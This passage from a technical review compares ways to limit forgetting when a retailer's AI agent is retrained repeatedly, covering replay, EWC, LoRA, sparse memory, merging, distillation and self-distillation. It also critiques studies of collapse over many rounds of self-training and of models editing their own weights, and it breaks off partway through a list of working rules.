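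The choice of optimiser explains part of this gap. The sparse method used plain gradient steps, while full training and LoRA used AdamW, which led to more learning but also more forgetting. With plain steps, one LoRA setting lowered F1 on the old questions from 0.14 to 0.09, a fall of 36%. However, it reached only 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Lin and colleagues also report that sparse updates still forgot less when all the methods used AdamW. But comparing 71% with 11% makes this advantage look larger than it would be with the same optimiser.

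The main obstacle is that few released models have memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small open model, by replacing parts of three layers. This immediately damaged the model because it removed weights the model was using. To repair the model, the researchers trained the new memory on thousands of general conversations before teaching it any facts.

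From that point on, sparse updates learned faster than full training, and full training made the model worse at school mathematics. This comparison starts from the repaired model, so it doesn't count the drawbacks of the replacement. The researchers also tried scoring the slots by how much each contributed to the KL divergence of batch usage from background usage. This worked better than Lin and colleagues' formula in one experiment and worse in another.

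Both studies taught models facts, which the retailer's agent could look up in a document. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and name coding skill learned from experience as a future goal. A skill may use many more slots than a fact, including some that other tasks need.

### Merging separately trained updates

Merging happens after training. The developer trains copies of the same checkpoint on different tasks and records how the weights changed in each copy. The merged model is

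merged weights = old weights + a × (parcel changes) + b × (returns changes)

with a and b usually between 0 and 1. Merging a single update with a = 0.5 puts the model halfway between the old and new checkpoints.

The curvature calculation suggests that a halfway point can be useful because half the update does only a quarter of the damage to the old task. Half the update also brings three-quarters of the improvement on the new task if the new weights are at a minimum of that task's loss and the loss has the same simple bowl shape. Real losses are less regular, and the weights between two distant checkpoints may be much worse than either checkpoint, so the developer has to test several values of a.

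With two updates, the damage to the old task also includes a term for their interaction, which is small if the updates change the model in unrelated ways but can be large otherwise. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that separate RL updates combined much better than separate SFT updates. Merging therefore seems to work best with updates that already interfere little with each other.

Training separate copies of a model and adding their changes together needs no old data, and the addition takes almost no computation. But each copy must start from the same checkpoint and is trained without the others' changes, so an agent can't use this method to learn about returns by building on what it learned about parcels.

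### Comparing the methods

A small share of varied replay is a good first choice for the retailer if it still has suitable data, because replay adds little computation and works with ordinary training software. CPO has the best results for RL without old data, but they come from one benchmark. Developers can also combine methods, for example by using replay while training a LoRA adapter. The retention figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

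| Method | Old data needed | Extra memory | Extra computation | Largest model tested (weights) | Measured retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Small, varied sample | Storage for the sample | About 1% more tokens for a 1% share | 1.27 billion | 1% share removed 51–96% of the avoidable rise in loss, according to the fitted formula |
| EWC | Once, to estimate importance | Two numbers per weight | Gradients over the old data | Small game-playing networks | Agents learned several Atari games; without EWC, only one |
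| CPO | None | Previous weights and a list of protected ones | Negligible | 8 billion | Lost 1.8 points, against 13.8 for GSPO |
| KL penalty on needed skills | Prompts for those skills | Copy of the initial model | Running that copy | 32 billion in the main experiments | Prevented collapse; no scores given |
| LoRA | None | Small adapter | None | 7 billion | 50.9% on old tests after code training, against 41.4% for full training |
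| Sparse memory | General text, once | About a billion numbers for the slots | Counting and ranking slots | 1.3 billion | F1 fell by 11%, against 71% for LoRA and 89% for full training |
| Merging | None | Copy of each update | Testing several mixtures | At least 1.5 billion | Kept 95% of the separate models' performance with RL and 66% with SFT |

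## Distillation on the model's own outputs

In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes its own answers, and a second model, the teacher, scores every token. This combines the main strengths of RL, which limits forgetting by training the model on its own answers, and SFT, which trains it on every token instead of one reward per attempt.

### Scoring every token

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives this loss for each token the student writes:

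token loss = log p(token, according to the student) − log p(token, according to the teacher)

The student and teacher receive the same prompt and the same partial answer. The token loss, averaged over the tokens the student might generate next, equals KL(student‖teacher), the reverse KL. The training software uses the negative of each token's loss as that token's advantage.

Suppose the retailer's agent is choosing the first word of its response to a late-parcel complaint.

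| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token loss | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.61 | −1.61 |
| search | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| apologise | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.53. If the agent searches for the order and then makes a mistake, distillation can penalise only the mistake, whereas GRPO would also discourage the search.

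Distillation can also take less compute. The teacher generates no text and can process all the tokens of an answer at once. The student needs only one attempt per prompt, because there is no group average to calculate, and the attempt can be incomplete. Software that already supports a KL penalty needs very little change, since the teacher replaces the reference model. Some software compares several likely tokens at each position instead of only the one the student sampled. LMSYS (2026) describes a training system, Miles, that supports both methods and can combine the teacher's scores with a reward.

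### Bringing back a lost behaviour

The teacher can be an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Thinking Machines Lab tested this while building an assistant for its own staff from Qwen3-8B. The researchers trained the model on internal company documents, either alone or in a mix with 30% chat answers written by the original model. They then distilled the original model into the model trained on the mix, using general chat prompts and no documents. IF-eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

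| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The mixed version after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed version had lost on IF-eval. The model's knowledge score also rose. It saw no documents at this stage, so the gain may have come from answering questions better. The researchers give no result for distillation after training on documents alone, so it is unclear whether the method could reverse the much larger fall to 45%. Neither changing the share of chat data nor using a LoRA adapter had prevented the loss.

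This method resembles pseudorehearsal, but the old checkpoint scores answers instead of writing them. The difference can matter, because when the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers with SFT, its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. They argue that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so each update moves the model a little and the stored answers become off-policy. In distillation, the student keeps writing new answers, and the fixed teacher pulls it back towards its original behaviour.

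Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) found less complete recovery in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on science questions, tool calls or medical questions, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. This recovered 56% of the average drop in score on six older tests after science training, 81% after tool-call training and 45% after medical training, with almost no effect on the new skill. The retailer could use the same method to restore its model's handling of warranty claims after a bad update, provided it had kept the old checkpoint and had suitable prompts.

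### Reported savings

Thinking Machines Lab also compared the compute needed to improve a model's mathematical ability. After SFT on 400,000 examples, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 training steps. The table compares that run with SFT and includes two comparisons of distillation with RL.

| Alternative to distillation | Reported saving | Not counted |
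|---|---|---|
| More SFT on existing examples | 9 times | Creating the examples; training the teacher |
| More SFT on new examples | About 30 times | Training the teacher |
| RL, in the Qwen team's own report | 10 times (1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920) | Training the teacher |
| RL, when an RL-trained teacher already exists | 50 to 100 times | The RL run that produced the teacher |

The SFT comparisons rely on an extrapolation that SFT would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. The researchers did not train on that many.

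In the experiment with the largest compute saving, 70 steps of RL improved a base model, and distillation then reproduced the improvement in a fresh copy of that model in fewer than ten steps. The method can help a developer move an existing skill into another checkpoint, but it doesn't cut the compute needed to discover a new skill by a factor of 50, because the RL has to be run first.

Small differences in AIME scores mean little. Robert and Qader (2026) point out in their review of self-distillation research, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that each AIME contest has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. Two rounds of sampling from the same model can differ by 15 points.

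### The model as its own teacher

A developer without a better model to use as the teacher can use self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. The student's prompt might contain only a complaint about a parcel, while the teacher's also contains a good reply written by staff. The student writes an answer, the teacher scores each token, and training moves the student towards how it would answer with the staff reply in its prompt.

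Shenfeld and colleagues call their version self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Without examples, their 7-billion-weight model chose the right tool call 42% of the time, and with them it succeeded every time. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL(teacher‖original) of 0.68. For a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT, the equivalent figure was 1.26. (The theory behind SDFT uses KL(student‖teacher), but the researchers got better results from KL(teacher‖student).)

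The next table gives accuracy in percent after training on each task separately. "Old" is the average of the six older tests.

| Training | Science | Old | Tool use | Old | Medicine | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| SFT, then recovery | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

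SDFT learned more than SFT on every task, and its average score on the older tests fell by at most one point. Instruction following fell more. After science training, it dropped from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with SFT.

The researchers then trained one model on all three tasks in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

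SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student model has to generate answers during training. Shenfeld and colleagues say that SDFT can still be quicker overall than SFT followed by a second recovery stage, which also involves generating answers.

### Learning from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) replaces the human demonstration with feedback on the student's attempt. In its method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the teacher's prompt might contain an error message from a failed program. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the prompt can include that attempt too. For the retailer's agent, a database error in the prompt could lead the teacher to give the wrong order number a low probability and leave the probabilities for the rest of the attempt almost unchanged.

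Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the RL method GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model's average on four other tests was 43.5% before training, 42.4% after SDPO and 41.8% after GRPO. SDPO appeared to learn faster than GRPO without forgetting more.

It is less clear how much compute each step takes. Hübotter and colleagues measured only a small overhead for SDPO over GRPO, since SDPO adds a scoring pass to the same group of attempts. Robert and Qader cite a comparison in which a step took 20.6 seconds with another self-distillation method and 11.2 seconds with GRPO. The scoring pass probably adds a smaller share of the time when the model spends most of each step generating attempts.

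### Replications with new problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the LiveCodeBench result. The original experiment trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases that check each program. They repeated the experiment with half the problems reserved for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy on those problems, in percentage points.

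| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO gained 17 to 18 points on the training problems, even on test cases it had not seen, so it had learned to solve those particular problems. The training set had only about 65 problems, but GRPO trained on the same set and improved on new problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects and tested it on the other four. On average, the model learned the chosen subject about equally well with SDPO and GRPO. After training on any of the four sciences, SDPO lowered the average for the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. After training on tool use, SDPO raised the average by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

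Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation with SFT, so these results don't contradict their main finding. Self-distillation may well forget less than SFT and more than RL. The results do conflict with Hübotter and colleagues' forgetting test, and the choice of old tasks may explain why. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO mostly helped with tasks very similar to the new one or very different from it, and did the most damage to tasks in between. The retailer's warranty claims could fall in this middle range.

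### Several tasks and a moving teacher

Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. The SDPO model learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% in mathematics compared with 44.7% for the GRPO model. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original 32.7%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category.

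That SDPO run used a frozen teacher. Many self-distillation methods instead move the teacher's weights a small fraction of the way towards the student's after each step, so the teacher improves too. When Wang and colleagues set this fraction to 5%, the model's performance collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. A teacher that changes quickly can pick up the student's errors and then reward them. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, using the current student as the teacher gave a best accuracy of 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 50.6% for one that was updated slowly.

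Wang and colleagues got better results by updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between. This raised the average score on five tests after mathematics training from 65.3% to 71.8%, even though the teacher changed about as much overall. They did not report whether it also prevents the collapse over several tasks.

Merging also helped. Keeping half of the SDPO update from mathematics training, and only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix, raised the model's logic score from 74.5% to 79.4% but lowered its mathematics score from 56.4% to 50.2%.

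Wang and colleagues' theory explains why on-policy data isn't enough to prevent this forgetting. RL with a simple reward favours the successful model closest to the original, but a self-teacher may favour one solution, so the student moves further from the original model than the task requires. In the lost-parcel example, refunds and replacements are both correct, but a teacher that has seen a refund may push the student towards refunds.

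### What the teacher sees

Other theoretical work is more favourable. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that, in their mixture model, SDFT can keep an old behaviour if the demonstration-guided teacher is strong enough. Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, represent reasoning as a path through a network, with many easy steps and a few essential ones. The teacher receives a hint that marks only the essential steps. Self-distillation then changes only the weights for the points where those steps begin, whereas SFT changes the weights all along the demonstrated path. This favourable result depends heavily on their assumption that tasks can conflict only over the easy steps, which self-distillation leaves unchanged.

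Real hints often have wider effects. Robert and Qader describe an experiment in which showing the teacher a full solution changed its scores at every token, including those the student had already got right. A critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones scored 5.27 points higher than the full solution. A developer could apply staff feedback in the same way, by correcting only the faulty part of the agent's reply instead of replacing the whole reply.

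A teacher that is given the answer also has less need to check its work. In other experiments that Robert and Qader review, self-distillation made models hesitate and backtrack less, and reduced the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. If the retailer's teacher prompt contains the order number, the teacher may skip the database search, and the student could learn to skip it too and guess. This damage is not inevitable. Shenfeld and colleagues improved the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 43.7% on medical questions, and it still wrote long answers.

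Sometimes the teacher's extra information doesn't help the student. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a mathematics method in which the teacher sees a solution and reasons at length, while the student answers with its reasoning mode off. The student's average score rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with this method, to 33.2% when the teacher saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the teacher saw no solution. The student hardly improved when the teacher's reasoning mode was also off. The gains came mainly from the student learning to reason at length in a mode meant for short answers.

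The student can also copy phrases that make no sense without the teacher's prompt. The models trained by Shenfeld and colleagues sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", although the user had supplied no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### Weak teachers

Small models often make poor self-teachers because they learn less from examples in a prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and seven points with 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they got better results by combining the two methods' advantages, with GRPO's weighted at 90%.

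Besides model size, self-distillation depends on whether the teacher and student reason in compatible ways. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights and found gains only when they did. Otherwise, answers grew longer without improving, or performance declined. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a separate teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's, and it must have abilities that are new to the student. A higher test score doesn't guarantee that a teacher meets both conditions.

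### Fewer kinds of answer

Self-distillation can raise a model's average score while reducing the variety of its answers. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied teachers that see one of the student's own successful attempts. Robert and Qader report their results for Qwen3-8B, where the chance of succeeding in one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

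The lost-parcel example shows how this can happen. The original model offers three replacements for every refund, and ideal RL keeps that ratio. In self-distillation, three-quarters of the successful attempts that the teacher sees would be replacements. Suppose a teacher that sees a replacement favours replacements by 27 to 1, while one that sees a refund favours refunds by 3 to 1. Each example has shifted the original odds by a factor of nine. A student that minimises KL(student‖teacher) averages the logarithms of the odds:

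0.75 × log 27 + 0.25 × log(1/3) = log 9

The student model now offers a replacement in nine-tenths of its responses and a refund in the rest. The next round trains on these responses, so refunds will become rarer still.

Shenfeld and colleagues found no such loss with SDFT, which improved the chance of success for every number of attempts up to 128. Their demonstrations came from outside the student model, which may have kept the student's most common answers from reinforcing themselves.

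### Long agent tasks

There is little evidence on long agent tasks. The tool-use training in these experiments covers choosing a correct tool call, not holding a long conversation with a customer. Token scores could be especially useful over many turns, because a single reward gives little information about which of a hundred actions caused a failure. But the basic loss covers only the next token, so an early search that helps much later gets no credit for it unless the teacher already gives that search a high probability.

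*On Policy Distillation*, a blog post by jianyuh (2026), summarises research that found the method brittle on long tasks when the teacher scored only the token the student had chosen. Comparing several candidate tokens shows more of the disagreement between the two models, but a developer would still need to test the agent on whole tasks.

### When to use distillation and when to use RL

Distillation from an earlier checkpoint suits a developer who wants to restore a specific lost behaviour. SDFT is a good alternative to SFT when the developer has demonstrations, such as staff replies to unusual complaints, but no reliable reward. SDFT requires that the model can use the demonstrations and that the new behaviour isn't too different from the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step.

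If software can check whether the agent resolved a complaint, GRPO is the safer choice for repeated training, given the results on new problems and successive tasks. SDPO may still help an agent learn one narrow task quickly, especially when failures produce informative error messages.

When a reward is the only signal available, the developer has to use RL to find a successful strategy, though distillation can later copy that strategy into another checkpoint. SDPO can also work with a reward alone by showing the teacher successful attempts, but this setup reduced variety in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' experiments. If every attempt fails and no other feedback is available, SDPO has no more to learn from than GRPO does.

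## What happens over many rounds of self-training

Most of the experiments so far trained a model once or on a few tasks in a row. A retailer that retrains its agent every week would run about 50 rounds a year, each starting from the model from the previous round. Small losses can add up, and one bad checkpoint can degrade every later round. The agent can fail in three ways, and each needs its own test.

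| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Training on returns makes the agent worse at warranty claims | Rerun the old test items |
| Within-task collapse | The agent gets better at parcel complaints, then much worse, while still training on them | Test held-out parcel complaints during training |
| Loss of plasticity | After 30 rounds, the agent can hardly learn a new returns system | Train the current model and the original release on the same new task, and compare |

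The table's last row describes a model losing its capacity to learn, even if it keeps every old skill. Zhu and colleagues may have seen this in the model that could not learn logic puzzles properly after supervised fine-tuning on three other subjects.

### Sutton's view of forgetting

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

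Continual backpropagation adds a step to backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the loss. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the network's output and regularly gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random input weights. A reset unit starts with no influence on the output, so resetting it disturbs the network little, and the network always has some fresh units to learn with.

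In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained neural networks, none of them language models, on long series of image-recognition tasks and on controlling a simulated walking robot as the friction of the floor changed. With ordinary training, the networks gradually became worse at learning, until they learned new image tasks no better than a shallow network. Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning.

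These experiments are good evidence that loss of plasticity can be cured, but weaker evidence that forgetting can, because they mostly scored each network on what it was currently learning. The same idea could help with forgetting, since a measure of which units are useful also identifies the units to protect. But which units look useful depends on the data used to measure them. A unit that contributes nothing to parcel complaints may be essential for replying in Portuguese, so resetting it could cause the forgetting that Sutton wants to cure.

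### A model that writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, introduced SEAL, a method in which the model writes the material for its own updates. Its inner loop changes the weights:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage.
2. The software trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the self-edit.
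3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage and is trained to write more like the one that led to the best answers. Zweiger and colleagues chose this method, rejection sampling, after finding GRPO unstable. They generate new self-edits in every round because a self-edit that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one.

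Accuracy on the questions reached 47.0% with self-edits, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. The self-edits also worked slightly better than training material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It made five attempts at each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%) succeeded. Before the outer loop trained it to choose settings, 20% of its attempts succeeded. The researchers picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, so the success rate would be lower on an ordinary selection of puzzles.

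In these results, each update started afresh. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another to the same model, its accuracy on earlier passages declined as the edits accumulated. SEAL's reward depends only on questions about the current passage, so it does nothing to prevent this decline. *STABLE* (2025) builds on SEAL's code and adds a gate that measures the damage from each edit, then shrinks or rejects the edit if the damage is too great.

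SEAL is also slow. An ordinary RL reward requires checking an answer, but SEAL has to train and test a separate copy of the model for every self-edit it considers, which takes 30 to 45 seconds per edit. Testing 1,000 edits one at a time would take 8 to 13 hours.

### Three rounds with elastic weight consolidation

Yu and colleagues tested whether elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changing important weights, reduces forgetting during self-training. Two small models learned anatomy, biochemistry and dentistry in turn from multiple-choice medical questions. In each round, a model answered up to 1,000 questions and explained its answers, and the software kept the correct attempts and trained a LoRA adapter on them. The researchers applied EWC to the adapter's weights. The table shows accuracy in percent after all three rounds.

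| Subject | Qwen3-0.6B | With EWC | Gain in points | Llama 3.2 3B | With EWC | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 29.4 | 30.5 | 1.1 | 68.9 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Biochemistry | 37.2 | 38.4 | 1.2 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 0.1 |
| Dentistry | 32.2 | 33.0 | 0.8 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 0.5 |

The Qwen model's 1.1-point gain in anatomy is too small to mean much. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the model had little knowledge of anatomy to lose. By the formula used earlier for comparing two models, reliably detecting a 1.1-point difference would take about 6,500 shared questions if a tenth of the results changed. The paper doesn't say how many test questions this experiment used, and it reports no repeated runs or error margins for it.

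EWC scored higher in all six comparisons, which is some evidence of a real effect. But the comparisons come from only two pairs of training runs, and one lucky run could raise all three of its scores. EWC also raised the dentistry scores, by 0.8 and 0.5 points, even though dentistry came last in training and the models had no time to forget it. At least part of the improvement therefore has a cause other than better retention. For the Qwen model, the gain in anatomy was only 0.3 points larger than the gain in dentistry.

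The experiment suggests that EWC does no harm over three rounds on closely related subjects, but a developer planning 50 rounds could not rely on it as the only protection against forgetting.

### Collapse without a change of task

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, studied models that became worse at the task they were training on. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming-contest problems with REINFORCE, using a reward of 1 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero, although the type of problem and the reward stayed the same.

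Lin suggests that training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to a few patterns that happened to earn rewards, which weakens its broader programming ability. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Lin did not track the variety of the model's programs during training.

To study repeated training, Lin ran chains of ten "campaigns", each with 20 training steps and each starting from a checkpoint of the one before. The experiments compared three ways to prevent a collapse:

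- **Early stopping** starts each campaign from the previous campaign's best checkpoint. It also limits the new campaign to three steps more than the previous one took to reach its peak, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 20.
- **CARE** (Capability-Aware Research Experience) compares the final score of each campaign with its peak. It then chooses whether to continue as before, run a shorter trial or reject the approach. Its design allows for tracking several abilities, but the version in the main experiments used only the programming score.
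- **GRPO** replaces REINFORCE as the training method.

The table gives the success rate at the end of the chain. Each seed is a separate run of the whole chain with different random choices.

| Training method | Control | Final score | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE | CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
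| GRPO | None | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO | CARE | 20.4% | 10.9–28.6% | 5 |
| GRPO | Early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

GRPO and early stopping ended with almost the same score, and both did better than plain REINFORCE, though the intervals overlap. Early stopping took about 22 GPU hours per chain instead of 40. Lin expected the two methods to work well together, because GRPO had not reduced the average drop in score from peak to end within a campaign. Two of the three chains that combined them finished slightly higher than GRPO alone. The third scored above 33% at the end of its eighth and ninth campaigns, then finished the tenth at zero.

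The order was different for a smaller model, with 3 billion weights. CARE reached 9.5%, early stopping 8.2%, GRPO 6.8% and plain REINFORCE 4.9%.

### Why the penalties failed

Lin also tried KL penalties in chains of three longer campaigns of 50 steps each. One penalty had a constant strength of 0.05, and the other grew stronger with each campaign. Lin calls the constant one "EWC", but this was not a test of EWC, because the penalty limits changes to the model's outputs and doesn't give any weight extra protection. All three runs peaked at 94% or higher in every campaign.

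| Penalty | End of first | Start of second | End of second | Start of third | End of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 63% | 75% | 69% | 22% |
| Constant | 7% | 56% | 10% | 75% | 8% |
| Growing | 0% | 63% | 6% | 63% | 0% |

Lin argues that the penalty holds the model close to the wrong reference. Each campaign uses its own starting model as the reference, so after a bad campaign the penalty pulls the model towards a damaged version of itself. Using the original release as the reference throughout would avoid this. But this can't explain the first campaign, in which the reference was undamaged and the run with the constant penalty still ended at 7%.

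A second reason is that such a weak penalty does almost nothing to stop the model from narrowing. In the lost-parcel example, dropping refunds and offering only replacements raises KL(new‖base) by 0.28. At a strength of 0.05, this adds a penalty of only 0.014, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

A stronger penalty might not have prevented the collapse either. A model that always fails gets less reward and a larger penalty than the original, so it is never the best solution at any penalty strength. A collapse is more likely to come from the training steps, such as updates that are too large or too noisy. Testing the model during training and going back to an earlier checkpoint if it gets worse addresses this more directly.

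### How much of the collapse was noise

The penalty results also raise doubts about the measurements. In five of the six transitions between campaigns, a model scored 10% or less at the end of one campaign and 56% or more at the start of the next, with no training in between.

Lin's appendix describes how this can happen. The score at each step is the share of 16 attempts that succeed on a single, randomly chosen problem, so it can peak on an easy problem and collapse on a hard one even if the model hasn't changed. If an unchanging model had a 25% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the problem, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the highest of 20 scores would on average be about 20 points above the last. The average fall in Lin's 20-step campaigns was 17 to 18 points. Most of a typical fall also happened in a single step, as it would if the software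 had moved from an easy problem to a hard one.

The same problem affects Lin's test of starting checkpoints. Lin took checkpoints from steps 50, 100 and 150 of the long run and trained each for another 20 steps. Their average scores over those 20 steps were 27%, 31% and 24%, which differ little. Their final scores were 81%, 77% and 0%, which seem to show that starting from the peak is far better than starting after the collapse. The averages are more reliable because each covers 20 problems, while each final score covers only one.

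Tests on held-out problems gave conflicting results on whether the training helped. In one, the untrained model solved 25.0% of the problems, while models trained with plain REINFORCE for five campaigns averaged 12.3%. In another, the trained models averaged 41.5%, compared with 34.2% for an untrained model with 32 billion weights.

Lin's chains therefore can't show that early stopping beats GRPO, or that either improves on the untrained model. Hong and colleagues provide better evidence that within-task collapse is real, since scores fell to zero in all their runs when training continued for long enough. Early stopping is still a sensible precaution because it takes little compute, but it needs a better signal than the score on one problem.

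### Editing weights without training

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, instead had Qwen3.5 models edit their own weights without gradients or training. Each model had access to its weights and its graded answers to mathematics problems. In a session of up to a few hours, it could write code to change its weights, run itself up to 20 times to test the changes, and then submit or withdraw the edit.

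The main experiment ran a 27-billion-parameter model in eight sessions. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 practice problems that the model could not see. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The researchers tested those three edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The gains below are in percentage points over the original model, which scored 57.2% on the new problems.

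| Session | Edit | Gain in the practice check | Gain on new problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | Reversed and enlarged one direction in the last layer's output | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 5.7 |
| 8 | Raised the same setting slightly in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 | 5.0 to 8.1 |

The setting in sessions 1 and 8 affects how quickly earlier text fades in certain layers. The model chose it because many of its practice answers reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished and were counted as failures. On the new problems, which had a 16,384-token limit, the session 8 edit reduced the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%. About 86% of finished answers were correct both before and after the edit, so the gain came from finishing more often rather than from better mathematics.

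Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another, and the result is the best of three separate attempts. Fan and colleagues write that the model in use "only gets better" over the sessions, but the practice check did not ensure this, because it compared each edit with the original model instead of the one in use. If session 8 had produced a gain of 1 point, its edit would still have replaced the better one from session 2. The three submitted edits happened to come in order of increasing quality, which would occur by chance one time in six.

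One advantage of starting from the original weights is that damage can't accumulate. However, the new problems were all mathematics, so the tests could not detect forgetting in other subjects, even though a change to 48 layers affects everything the model does.

The smaller models failed in earlier sessions, which did not include the practice check. About 90% of the 2-billion-weight model's code produced errors, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights and solved nothing in any of its 17 tests of the changes. It kept adding noise but eventually withdrew all the changes. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal any damage. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. A practice check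 would probably have caught this mistake. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with size, but they ran only one such session with each smaller model.

The researchers also overwrote a small block of weights in a copy of the largest model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. This repair could be useful if no clean copy existed, but loading a saved checkpoint would have restored all the lost accuracy.

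### When to stop, go back or start again

No experiment has tested a complete procedure over dozens of rounds with a language-model agent. The results so far support the following working rule, whose thresholds are starting points for the developer to adjust.

1. **Keep two checkpoints permanently available:** the original release and the last version that passed all its tests.
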